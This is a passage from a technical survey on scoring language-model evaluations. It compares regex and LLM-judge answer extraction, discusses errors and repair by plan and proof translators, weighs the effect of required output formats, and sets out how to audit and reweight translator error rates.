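*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) tested ten language models on three tasks in formal logic: translating sentences into formulas, picking out which of six conclusions followed from some premises, and building countermodels. A countermodel is a small made-up world in which an argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false. GPT-4o converted each response into a standard form, and a theorem prover checked the formulas and countermodels. This set-up closely resembles a planning evaluation with a language-model translator.

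To check GPT-4o's extractions, Rabern and colleagues drew 100 responses at random, balanced across the tasks. They first had GPT-4o itself judge whether each extraction was faithful, given the task, the response and the extracted answer. It flagged five cases. A person then read those five and ten of the other 95.

In one flagged case, the model under test had changed part of its countermodel midway through the response, and GPT-4o had extracted the old version. In another, the model had written a malformed formula, and GPT-4o had copied it unchanged. The other three flagged responses contradicted themselves, and the reviewer thought GPT-4o's reading was reasonable. Rabern and colleagues counted one clear failure and one ambiguous case, which gave an accuracy of 98 to 99%.

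The ambiguous case is presumably the malformed formula, which GPT-4o left unrepaired. By the standard of faithful translation, GPT-4o was right, because a faithful translation keeps the mistakes of the model under test. It looked like a possible failure because the scoring procedure aimed to repair such formulas.

A bigger problem is how few of the unflagged cases the person read. If a share $r$ of the unflagged extractions were wrong, ten random ones would all be clean with probability $(1-r)^{10}$. This falls to 5% at

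$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

Ten cases without errors are therefore, on their own, consistent with an error rate of up to about 26% among the unflagged extractions. If the person had read all 100 and found one error, the upper limit would have been about 5%.

An error rate near 26% is unlikely, because GPT-4o would have had to miss about 25 errors while catching only one or two. It also wasn't simply approving its own work, since three of its five flags were false alarms. But the 98 to 99% figure still relies on GPT-4o's judgement of the 95 cases it passed. GPT-4o had made those extractions itself, so if it misread a response then, it may well have misread it the same way when checking.

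Another experiment in the same paper shows why an extractor should be able to return nothing. Rabern and colleagues trained a small Llama model on formulas and countermodels, then tested it on choosing conclusions. Its accuracy fell from 36.7% to 21.3%, mostly because it chose a conclusion less often. The share of responses with a choice fell from 97.3% to 61.0%, while accuracy among those responses barely changed, from 37.7% to 35.0%. The extractor had marked responses without a choice as indeterminate. If it had guessed an answer every time, the drop in accuracy could have been mistaken for a loss of reasoning ability.

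### Fixed patterns and language models against human verdicts

Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *xFinder* that the regular expressions in the best existing evaluation software extracted 74.4% of answers correctly. A model with only 500 million parameters, trained for the task, extracted 93.4% correctly.

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, compares two scoring methods with human verdicts. One method searched each response for the answer with regular expressions. The other asked three language models to judge each response and averaged their verdicts. The prompts asked the evaluated models to answer with "the answer is X". Human annotators read 1,200 responses, 100 from each of three evaluated models on each of four benchmarks, and marked whether the final answer matched the correct one.

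These are the models' average scores over the four benchmarks:

| Model | Regular expressions | Language-model judges | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8% | 74.2% | 74.3% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 62.8% | 77.9% | 77.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 66.8% | 70.1% | 69.5% |

Gemma ranks first of the three models when regular expressions score the answers and last when human readers do. It kept to the requested format, while the other two often put their answers in bold, italics or a box. The largest gap was for Llama on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, where it scored 57% with the regular expressions and 92% with the human readers. If the regular expressions marked no wrong answers as correct, their false negative rate was 38%.

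The judges' scores were within two points of the human scores for every model and benchmark. But fixed patterns did better when a model followed the format. On three of the four benchmarks, the patterns matched the human readers on all of Gemma's responses. One of these was MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, where Gemma scored 59% under both the human readers and the patterns, and 61% under the judges. If the judges failed none of Gemma's right answers, they passed about 5% of its wrong ones.

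The judges also had an easier task than most extractors because their prompt included the correct answer, so they only had to decide whether the response matched it. However, a judge given the correct answer may report a match even when the response never commits to that answer.

### Finding an answer and recognising it

A rule-based scorer can miss a correct answer through a parsing failure, where it doesn't find the answer in the response, or a matching failure, where it finds the answer but doesn't recognise that it means the same as the reference. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues separated the two in their study of 36 models and give an example of each. Llama-3 1B explained an abbreviation correctly but never wrote "Final answer:", so the scorer found nothing. Falcon-3 7B wrote "Final answer:" before the correct number, 45, but used typesetting code to put the number in a box. The scorer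 extracted the boxed number but failed to match it with a plain "45".

The table shows how many percentage points each kind of failure added to or took from a model's score. The parts don't always add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model | Task | Total change | From parsing | From matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | Open-ended maths | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3 8B | Multiple choice | −23.3 | −0.9 | −22.3 |
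| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Quoting from a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |

Parsing failures are easy to count, but the count is a poor guide to how much the score is off. Gemma lost 28.7 points on the quoting tasks even though almost all of its responses parsed. On a 2024 mathematics competition with 30 problems, none of Llama-3 1B's responses parsed, but it lost only 3.3 points because it had solved just one problem.

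To save money, an evaluator might try fixed patterns first and use a model only when the patterns find no answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested this with a small classifier they had trained to judge answers. On multiple-choice questions, the patterns alone gave the right verdict for 88.8% of responses. Adding the classifier as a fallback raised this only to 90.5%, although the classifier reached 97.7% when it judged every response. The fallback was not used on responses where the patterns had extracted an answer that didn't match the reference.

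A planning evaluation with a similar fallback would have the same weakness. A template that takes the verb as the action and the nouns as its objects, in order, would turn "On top of B, stack A" into `(stack B A)`. Because the template returned a formal action, the evaluator's software would never send the sentence to the language model.

Some language models are less accurate than fixed patterns. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, regular expressions gave the right verdict for 88.1% of responses, compared with 98.6% for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 and 50.2% for the 0.6-billion-parameter version.

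Those percentages use another language model's verdicts as the standard, so Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had 11 people label 3,212 responses to check those verdicts. The people disagreed with the model on 80 responses. About a third of these were ambiguous enough to judge either way. In another 22%, the model made a mistake on a long answer with several intermediate results. Plain reading errors by the people accounted for 19%, and those by the model for 17%. Blaming the model for every disagreement would therefore overstate its error rate, so auditors should have someone reread the disputed cases.

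### Extraction success depends on the model under test

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, report how often each of their extraction rules worked for 13 models. The models answered questions from MMLU-Pro and had to write out their chosen option in full after the words "the answer is". The software tried four rules in order:

1. Take the text after "answer is".
2. Take the text after "Answer:".
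3. Look for the exact wording of one of the options anywhere in the response.
4. Take the last sentence.

The first rule was enough for more than 95% of responses from ten of the models, 91.8% from gpt-oss-20b, and 83.8% and 72.8% from two DeepSeek models. Nowak and colleagues read the DeepSeek responses and found that most of the failures were due to formatting, such as missing spaces.

The rate of complete failure was still almost zero for every model, because the last rule returns a sentence from nearly any response. For the DeepSeek model with the most formatting problems, 17.1% of the extractions came from this rule. A small model then compared the extracted text with the options and chose the one closest in meaning, even if the response contained no final choice. So the near-zero failure rate doesn't show that the software recovered the models' actual answers.

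### A case where fixed patterns scored higher

*Noise or Nuance* (Clay, Jiménez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2025) found that a language model did much worse than regular expressions at extracting answers from Qwen3 8B's responses. The task was to fill gaps in a knowledge base, a collection of facts that each link two things by a relation. Qwen3 8B received one thing and the relation, such as a country and "shares a land border with", and had to supply the other. An extractor then reduced a response like "The answer is Isla Nublar" to the name alone. The regular expressions did this by picking out numbers and groups of capitalised words.

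| Extraction method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions only | 0.268 | 0.300 | 0.283 |
| Regular expressions, with a language model if they found nothing | 0.101 | 0.310 | 0.152 |
| Language model only | 0.088 | 0.270 | 0.133 |

All three methods had similar recall, finding about the same share of the correct facts. Methods that used the language model had lower precision, with a much larger share of wrong answers. Clay and colleagues suspect that the model added poor answers of its own.

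Another possible explanation is that the language model faithfully extracted wrong answers that the regular expressions discarded. Clay and colleagues noticed that Qwen usually formatted its answers consistently, and suggest that discarding the exceptions may have done no harm. The scores can't confirm this explanation because they measure whether the extracted answers match the true facts, not whether they match what the responses stated. The test also used only 100 items and one fairly weak model.

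A later step gives better evidence that the language model invented answers. The model merged answers that meant the same thing and was supposed to keep only those that appeared at least twice. Filtering can only remove answers, so recall should have stayed the same or fallen, but it rose from 0.310 to 0.341. Clay and colleagues think the model may have introduced new answers while merging.

Even so, the language model was better at merging than a program that counted identical strings, with an F1 of 0.205 against 0.147. Unlike the counting program, a language model can recognise "NYC" and "New York City" as the same place.

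### Which errors are worse?

Fixed patterns mostly err by marking correct answers wrong. Language models do this less often, but they can credit the model under test with correct answers it never gave. In these audits, the errors from fixed patterns were usually much larger. They lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 35 points, while the language-model judges never put a score more than two points above the human one.

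This favours a capable language model as the extractor when response formats vary. When the evaluated model follows the format closely, as Gemma did on multiple-choice questions, fixed patterns are just as accurate and cannot use knowledge of the problem to improve an answer.

### What carries over to plans

The dependence on the model under test should carry over most directly to plan translation, because a model that leaves out spaces or puts its answers in boxes will probably do the same when it writes a plan.

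A translator has to decide once per response which version of the plan is final, and then translate every action in that version. An accuracy of 98 or 99% per response therefore does not carry over directly to whole plans, and it should not be treated as an accuracy per action either. If the translator chooses the wrong version with probability $d$, the share of valid $n$-step plans that survive translation is $(1-d)\,q^n$ instead of the $q^n$ calculated earlier, where $q$ is the accuracy per action. With $d = 0.01$ and $q = 0.999$, the share for 40-step plans falls only from 96% to 95%.

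We learn mostly about $d$ from audits of single-letter answers. The countermodels in LogicSkills are more like plans, because each one assigns values to several names and properties, and many different countermodels can be correct. In the one clear error in that audit, the extractor took a version that the model had later revised, which could also happen with plans.

The results for judges that see the correct answer are harder to apply to plans. Most planning problems have many valid plans, so a judge can't check a model's plan just by comparing it with a reference. It could compare the formal plan with the original text, but that is a longer and more detailed comparison than checking whether two numbers are equal.

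Accidental false positives should be rarer for plans than for multiple-choice answers. If an extractor misreads a wrong answer to a four-option question and returns one of the other letters at random, it picks the correct one a third of the time. A random extraction error almost never makes an invalid plan valid, so the greater risk with plans is that the extractor corrects their mistakes while translating them.

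One way to limit repair is to withhold information. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy by training a second version of their classifier that saw the response and the reference answer but not the question. Accuracy was unchanged on open-ended maths and fell by only 0.4 points on multiple choice. On the quoting tasks, where the question helps to show what an answer means, it fell from 89.2% to 84.2%. Hiding the starting state and the goal from a plan translator may likewise reduce accuracy only slightly, except where the wording is ambiguous.

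## Evaluations that take formal plans directly

An evaluator can avoid translation errors by having the model under test read the problem and write its plan in PDDL. A validator then checks the plan exactly as written, so no translation model can introduce errors into a correct plan or fix errors in a wrong one.

### How Corrêa and colleagues ran the test

Corrêa and colleagues used this design to compare language models with planning programs. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each to reduce the risk that a model had seen the tasks in training. Besides Blocksworld, the domains include Miconic, where an elevator carries passengers to their floors, and Spanner, where an agent collects spanners to tighten nuts.

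Each prompt contained the domain file, the task file, worked examples from two other domains, and a checklist. The checklist required the plan to be inside "plan" tags and to use only the domain's actions, with the right number of arguments. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. A task counted as solved if the output contained a plan that passed VAL.

The planning programs had 30 minutes per task. Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of them, won a track of the 2023 competition. LAMA is an older program that researchers often use as a baseline. In the obfuscated version, random strings replaced all the names.

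| Model or program | Solved, standard names (of 360) | Solved, obfuscated names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The totals don't show how much the results differed between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. On the 45 tasks about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

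A short program can extract a tagged plan from a response in any domain. The appendix doesn't include that program, and Corrêa and colleagues promise to release their code when a journal accepts the paper. Until then, it is unclear how they scored a correct plan without tags or a response with two tagged plans. If either plan could pass, the model effectively had a second attempt. Such cases were probably rare for the best models. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved every Spanner task, so none of those 135 responses failed because of a missing tag or a misspelled action.

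Models released since then may well solve more of these tasks. Later studies that use validators have mostly examined other questions. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) describes 1,800 runs by language-model agents in which every plan and executed action was checked against a hidden formal model. Success varied more among the four models than among the six ways of prompting them or the three ways of building the agent.

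### Plans too long to translate safely

The design is most useful for long plans because it avoids translation errors, which become more likely as plans get longer. Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729 for the elevator domain. If GPT-5 had written that plan in English and a translator got each step right 99.9% of the time, the plan would have had an 18% chance of still being valid after translation, assuming as before that errors are independent and always harmful. For a 95% chance, the translator could make only about one error in 34,000 steps.

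Scores on obfuscated problems are also easier to interpret here than in the o1 evaluation, where GPT-4o-mini had to copy the random strings. The fall in score from 205 to 152 is due entirely to GPT-5.

GPT-5's lower score may still not be entirely due to weaker planning, because the model also had to copy random strings. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced a growing share of the names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 27 problems with the original names and 16 with every name replaced. Debnath and colleagues attribute the fall to a rising rate of malformed and inapplicable actions. A malformed action can come from a copying mistake, whereas an inapplicable one, such as picking up a covered block, usually comes from a planning mistake. Their program counted a plan as failed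 if it contained either kind of action.

### What the score leaves out

A model that plans well may still make errors when writing PDDL. If it finds a correct plan for a share $p$ of the problems and writes a correct plan without a format error with probability $w$, its score is $pw$. Format errors lower the score in the same way as a translator's false negatives, and the loss also grows with plan length if the model makes errors at a steady rate.

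Whether to count these errors depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If the model will control software that reads PDDL, a missing argument is a real failure. If the evaluator wants to know whether the model can plan, counting these errors makes the score too low. Corrêa and colleagues don't report how many failures came from malformed plans, so they could account for anywhere from none to all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 115 failures.

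The prompt also told models to provide only the plan. This hardly restricts a model like GPT-5, which reasons before it starts its visible answer. GPT-4.1 does not reason before answering, so if it followed the instruction, it had to write the first action without working anything out. That instruction could explain part of the gap between GPT-4.1's 20 solved tasks and GPT-5's 205.

These evaluations also leave out ordinary language. Someone asking for help with deliveries might omit half of what a PDDL file contains, and a score on PDDL problems doesn't show how well a model would plan from such a request.

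### LexiCon's compromise

An evaluation can pose problems in English without needing a translating model if it requires answers in a fixed format. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that does this in five environments, including Blocksworld, Logistics and household tasks. Templates turn each formal problem into English, and the model has to answer with a list of actions such as `pick purple_box_1 room_1`. Each problem also adds constraints on the whole course of the plan, for example that a green door must stay locked throughout.

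When a line doesn't fit the format, the software replaces it with the domain action at the smallest *edit distance*. This is usually the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one string into another. For example, `(pickup a)` is one insertion away from `(pick-up a)`. The rule repairs typos like this well and always gives the same result for the same line.

However, two actions with similar spellings can have very different meanings. Suppose a model faces the three-block problem, where the goal is to have A on B. It correctly moves C to the table and picks up A, then ends with one of these lines:

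| Last line | Natural meaning | Nearest action | Verdict on the natural meaning | Verdict after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(stack a table)` | Put A on the table | `(stack a b)`, 4 edits | Fail | Pass |
| `(put-down a b)` | Put A down on B | `(put-down a)` or `(put-down b)`, 2 edits | Pass | Fail |

In the first row, the model put A in the wrong place. Deleting four letters from "table" leaves "b", so the nearest action (ignoring the impossible one of stacking A on itself) happens to achieve the goal, and a fixed rule with no information about the goal repairs the plan. In the second row, `(stack a b)` was the right reading but is seven edits away, so the rule ruins a plan that most readers would accept.

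Repairs like the first should be fairly rare, because LexiCon's rule compares spellings without considering the current state or the goal. They would be more common if an evaluator searched only the actions that are legal at that point in the plan, because every malformed line would then become a legal action.

Mantenoglou and colleagues report how many plans needed this matching, which limits how far it can have changed the scores. They tested each setting on 30 problems, so 3% is a single plan:

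| Model | Share of plans that needed matching |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0–3% |
| o3 | 0–3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0–3% in four environments, 70–81% in household tasks |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0–50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10–96% |

Matching can have changed the verdict on at most one in 30 of GPT-5's plans. Claude's scores depend heavily on whether matching is allowed. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the share of Claude's plans that needed matching rose from 36% with one constraint to 96% with ten. A strict rule would have failed nearly all the plans with ten constraints, though few models solved many problems that hard.

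The same figures can also show that the format did not cause a low score. o3 found a shortest plan for 76% of Blocksworld problems with one constraint and for none with ten. None of its plans needed matching in either case, so the added constraints must have lowered the score for some reason other than the format.

### The dispute over format restrictions

A required format might also make a model reason less well, even when its output is correctly formatted. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu et al., 2024) argues this after comparing free text with JSON and two similar formats. On GSM8K maths problems, Llama-3-8B scored 75.1% in free text and 48.9% when it had to fill in prescribed JSON fields. Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 86.5% to 23.4%. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score barely changed, and a required format often helped on classification tasks.

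Some of these losses had little to do with reasoning. About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers to the maths problems didn't parse, which could account for most of its drop in score. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in JSON mode, so it answered before reasoning. When Tam and colleagues asked for JSON without prescribing the fields, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% on the maths problems, slightly higher than its free-text score.

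Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, published a reply for .txt, a company that sells tools for structured output. One of the JSON prompts had told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or the fields it had to fill in. With better prompts, Llama-3-8B did slightly better with enforced structure on all three reasoning tasks:

| Task | Free output | Enforced structure |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 77% | 78% |
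| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

Kurt also objected that Tam and colleagues had used a language model to extract the answers and called it a "perfect text parser". The same recorded responses to the letter puzzle scored 35% when a strict text pattern extracted the answers, 57% when the language model did, and 61% with a looser set of patterns. Kurt wrote the looser patterns after looking at what the strict one had missed, so they may not do as well on new responses. But the 22-point gap between the first two methods is about the size of many of the effects in dispute.

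Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reran the experiments and confirmed Kurt's conclusion for Llama-3-8B. For GPT-4o-mini, the format made little difference on maths or last letters but lowered scores on shuffled objects, where the model has to work out the position of objects after a series of swaps. Without worked examples, the model scored 95.1% in free text and 89.8% with an enforced JSON format. With three examples, the scores were 92.7% and 65.9%. This is the most worrying of the three results for planning evaluations, because a planner also has to keep track of a changing state.

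### Newer evidence

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that how much a required output format hurts performance depends on the model. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested 11 models with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format. The constraint often helped base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and often hurt instruction-tuned models on tasks that required generating text.

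*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free text with four formats on science questions, maths and logic puzzles. When the prompt requested a format but the software didn't enforce it, all six open-weight models lost accuracy on average, by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, gained 1.2 to 2.5 points. For the open models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6.

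Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found much larger losses on hard competition maths:

| Model | Problems | Free reasoning | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MATH, hardest level | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MATH, hardest level | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | MATH, hardest level | 62.3% | 34.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | AIME | 96.2% | 91.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in Fan's experiment and none in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, probably because Fan's format required more text. Lee and colleagues asked for a reasoning field and an answer field. Fan also asked for the known values, the approach and a check of each step, and Haiku often ran out of tokens before it finished. GPT-4o-mini's loss remained even with four times the token limit, so truncation can't explain every case. Opus 4.7's loss amounts to seven problems out of 133.

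Fan argues that requiring a format lowers a model's score only slightly when the model has spare capacity. On the easier GSM8K problems, JSON changed no model's score by more than four points. This is consistent with *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which, according to Fan, found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

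None of these experiments asked for a plan in PDDL. A PDDL plan is a list of actions, which is simpler than Fan's JSON, but the names and arguments have to be exactly right. AutoPlanBench's comparison of PDDL with English can't isolate the effect of the format, because only the English answers went through a translator. Requiring PDDL probably lowers the strongest current models' scores only slightly on problems well within their ability, and Opus 4.7's result suggests that it may lower them more on the hardest problems.

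### Reasoning first, formatting second

Scores fall most when a model has no room to reason. Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to answer through a function call, which in practice meant it could write only in the call's fields. It solved 10% of the hard maths problems, compared with 60% when it could reason freely.

Most of the loss disappears if the model reasons in free text and then formats its answer. When Haiku did this in Fan's experiment, its score rose from 54% to 82%, close to the 89% it reached with no required format. Lee and colleagues had the open models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call. Accuracy was significantly higher than with a single call in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly lower in two. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a way to do both steps in one response, with the software enforcing the format only after the model produces a trigger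 token.

A planning evaluator can do something similar by letting the model write any amount of text before the tagged plan. The evaluator can also request the formal plan in a second call, but then the model under test has to translate its own free-text plan, and it may drop a step or correct a mistake. Because the model makes any corrections itself, the final score still measures one model, but it no longer shows whether the original free-text plan would have worked.

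## How to validate a translator

A planner that can produce wrong plans needs a validator after it, as Katz, Kokel and colleagues argue in *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* (2025). The validator can't catch a translator's errors, so an evaluator who accepts free-text plans has to test the translator separately. It makes sense to start with artificial plans, which can be used before running any model under test, and then audit real answers.

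### Round-trip tests

In a round-trip test, the evaluator starts with formal plans, converts them to English, and runs the English through the translator. Each plan should come back unchanged, so a program can compare the two versions action by action. This is simpler than the comparison in Planetarium, which needed an elaborate algorithm to compare whole problems, because a plan is only a list of actions.

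*Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (2024) describes the same kind of test for logical formulas. A language model translates a formula into English and back, and a theorem prover checks whether the resulting formula is equivalent to the original. In an earlier version, *∀uto∃val* (2024), the software clears the model's context between the two translations so that the model can't copy the original formula.

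A round trip reveals dropped steps and swapped arguments. It is especially good at exposing systematic errors. For example, if the translator gets the argument order wrong in every truck-driving action, a few plans with that action are enough to reveal the error.

The test can miss an error if the same model writes the English and translates it back. If the model wrongly describes `(stack A B)` as "put B on A" and later reads that phrase the same way, the plan comes back unchanged. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, which starts from text instead of a formula, similarly warns that two formal versions can agree on the same wrong meaning. A different model, or a person, should therefore write the English.

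A round-trip test doesn't catch errors in the domain's own vocabulary. According to Katz and colleagues, an early version of AutoPlanBench described the action `(get-pop ?x)`, which fetches a soda, as "get population of an object". AutoPlanBench's translator has a list that pairs each action with its phrase, so a round trip would still return the correct action. A person can catch such mistakes by reading the list once.

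The English descriptions used for testing should also vary in wording. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* notes that test descriptions are often too close to the formal answer, which makes translation look easier than it is. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026), two language models restated 744 mathematical problems and their proofs in four new styles. On competition problems in their original wording, the specialised system ProofBridge had a rate of fully correct translations 4.1 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but Gemini did better in all four new styles.

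Paraphrasing can introduce errors of its own. Gui and colleagues used a program to confirm that 96.4% of the paraphrases kept every number and symbol, and found only formatting differences in the rest. A program can similarly check that each line of a paraphrased plan still names the right objects.

A reasonable test has about 300 plans that together cover every action in every domain, including some plans as long as the longest expected answer. Some can be random sequences of actions, because context doesn't help predict the next action in those. But clean plans contain no mistakes that the translator might repair, and they lack the abandoned drafts and explanations found in real answers.

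### Planted mistakes

To measure repair, the evaluator writes a correct plan in English, introduces one mistake, and checks whether the mistake survives translation. These examples use the three-block problem, where C is on A and the goal is to have A on B:

| Mistake | Text | Faithful translation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Unstack C from A. Pick up A. Stack A on B. | unstack C A, pick-up A, stack A B | Adds put-down C |
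| Swapped objects | Unstack C from A. Put down C. Pick up A. Stack B on A. | unstack C A, put-down C, pick-up A, stack B A | Ends with stack A B |
| Forbidden move | Slide A out from under C. Put A on B. | None for the first sentence | Moves C to the table first |

A validator should first confirm that each damaged plan fails, since some changes are harmless. The evaluator then counts the translator's repairs, including any that leave the plan invalid for another reason. The same batch should include undamaged plans, because a translator that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

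Gui and colleagues ran a large version of this test on mathematical proofs. They made 2,637 edits, each changing a number, reversing a symbol or deleting the justification for a step, and used a program to confirm that nothing else had changed. Then they classified each translation as faithful to the edit, restored to the original, or unclear.

When an edit changed a number or symbol in the proof, four theorem-proving models and Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the original in about 94% of the clear cases. Two systems built for translating proofs did so in 58% and 74%. When Gui and colleagues deleted a justification, Gemini filled the gap in 79% of the clear cases on one set of problems and 64% on the other.

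These rates are surprising because Gemini 3.1 Pro made relatively few repairs in the experiment by Cornish and colleagues. The set-up may explain the difference. Cornish and colleagues had the models translate individual steps, whereas Gui and colleagues supplied the theorem and the rest of the proof and asked for Lean code that compiles, which gave the model the information it needed to correct mistakes and a reason to do so. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a published repair rate, even for the same model, and has to test the translator with the prompt that the evaluation will use.

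A translator that scores well on correct input may still fail on other input. *One Scale, Four Texts* (Rovai and Rovai, 2026) gave language models published rules for grading diabetic eye disease and asked them to apply the rules exactly as written. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with reasoning off, answered all 45 ordinary cases correctly. But it also assigned a grade in 12 of 13 cases that no grade covered, although the prompt allowed it to answer "none".

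With 100 examples of each kind of mistake, an evaluator can detect a translator that repairs one kind but not another. The repair rate measured this way will probably overestimate $\alpha$, because many real plans have more than one mistake.

### Human audit

Real answers contain mistakes and wording that nobody thought to plant. For each audited answer, two annotators independently compare the text with the formal plan. If the plan doesn't match the text, they write a faithful translation, and a program runs it through the validator. If the new verdict differs from the original, the original was wrong. Xu and colleagues similarly replaced their translator's output with the correct conditions and measured the change in success.

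Annotators shouldn't be told whether a plan passed. Someone who knows it passed has less reason to look for a repair, and someone who knows it failed may read the text too generously. Annotators do need the starting state to interpret ambiguous phrases like "pick up C".

They also need written rules. These are one workable set:

| Case | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implied step | Add it only if it moves an object that the sentence names | "Move C to the table" includes lifting C, but "Put A on B" doesn't include moving C |
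| Unclear destination | Return no plan and count the case separately | "Get C out of the way" |
| Revised draft | Translate the last plan that the model presents as complete | Ignore the steps before "Wait, C is in the way" |
| Plan given twice | Translate it once | A list with explanations, then the same list without them |
| Empty plan | Accept it only if the text states that no action is necessary | "The goal already holds" |
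| Claim that no plan exists | Use a separate label, never an empty plan | "This problem is unsolvable" |
| Forbidden move | Keep it as an unknown action, so that the plan fails | "Slide A out from under C" |

Other rules are defensible, especially for unclear destinations. The evaluator should choose the rules before scoring, because they determine which translations count as faithful and so affect both error rates.

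Guo and colleagues used a similar procedure for students' proofs. Two researchers who knew the course independently judged 20% of the sessions, and the instructor settled their disagreements. Four of the 1,159 steps were too ambiguous to judge.

Agreement can be poor even among experts with written instructions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Comparing a plan with its translation should be easier, but a trial on about 30 answers would show which rules need rewriting.

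The annotators can miss errors too, especially in a plan with hundreds of nearly identical steps. Rovai and Rovai tested their checking software on ten deliberately damaged copies of their data, each of which had to trigger the right error message. An evaluator can test annotators the same way by mixing known mistranslations into their batch. If the annotators miss two out of ten, the error rate from the audit is too low.

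### How many answers to audit

The calculation used earlier for the LogicSkills audit works for larger samples too. If a random sample of $n$ answers contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. This value is a one-sided limit, which is appropriate when the evaluator only wants to know how high the rate could be. The upper end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval is slightly higher:

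| Errors found | Answers checked | One-sided 95% limit | Upper end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.6% | 1.8% |

These limits hold only if the answers are independent. A hundred answers built from the same five sentences provide much less evidence, especially if the software reuses stored translations.

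The translator's error rate can differ between models, domains and plan lengths, so the sample has to include all of them. Passes and failures also need separate samples, because a random sample of a strong model's answers would be nearly all passes and might include too few failures to find good plans that failed because of translation errors.

Four models, three domains, two ranges of plan length and two verdicts make 48 groups, so reading 100 answers from each would mean reading 4,800. A smaller design is to read 100 passes and 100 failures for each model, spread evenly over the domains and lengths, for a total of 800. Each group then has about 16 answers. With no errors in 16, the true error rate could still be 17%, so this design can reveal only large problems within a single group.

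### Reweighting the results

Sampling by verdict makes the audit more efficient, but the evaluator can't calculate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ directly from the audited answers, because the sample contains passes and failures in different proportions from the full evaluation.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 pass and 100 fail. The evaluator audits 100 of the passes and all 100 failures. One of the audited passes should have failed, and 20 of the failures should have passed.

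Each audited pass represents nine passes in the full evaluation, so there are about 9 bad plans and 891 good ones among the passes. Among the failures, 20 plans are good and 80 are bad. The estimates are therefore

$$\beta = \frac{20}{891 + 20} \approx 2.2\%, \qquad \alpha = \frac{9}{9 + 80} \approx 10.1\%.$$

Without reweighting, the evaluator would estimate $\beta$ as $20/(99+20)$, or 16.8%, which is about eight times too high, and $\alpha$ as $1/(1+80)$, or 1.2%, which is about eight times too low.

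In general, let $P$ and $F$ be the numbers of passes and failures in the full evaluation. Let $f$ be the share of audited passes that should have failed, and $g$ the share of audited failures that should have passed. Then

$$\beta = \frac{gF}{gF + (1-f)P}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{fP}{fP + (1-g)F}.$$

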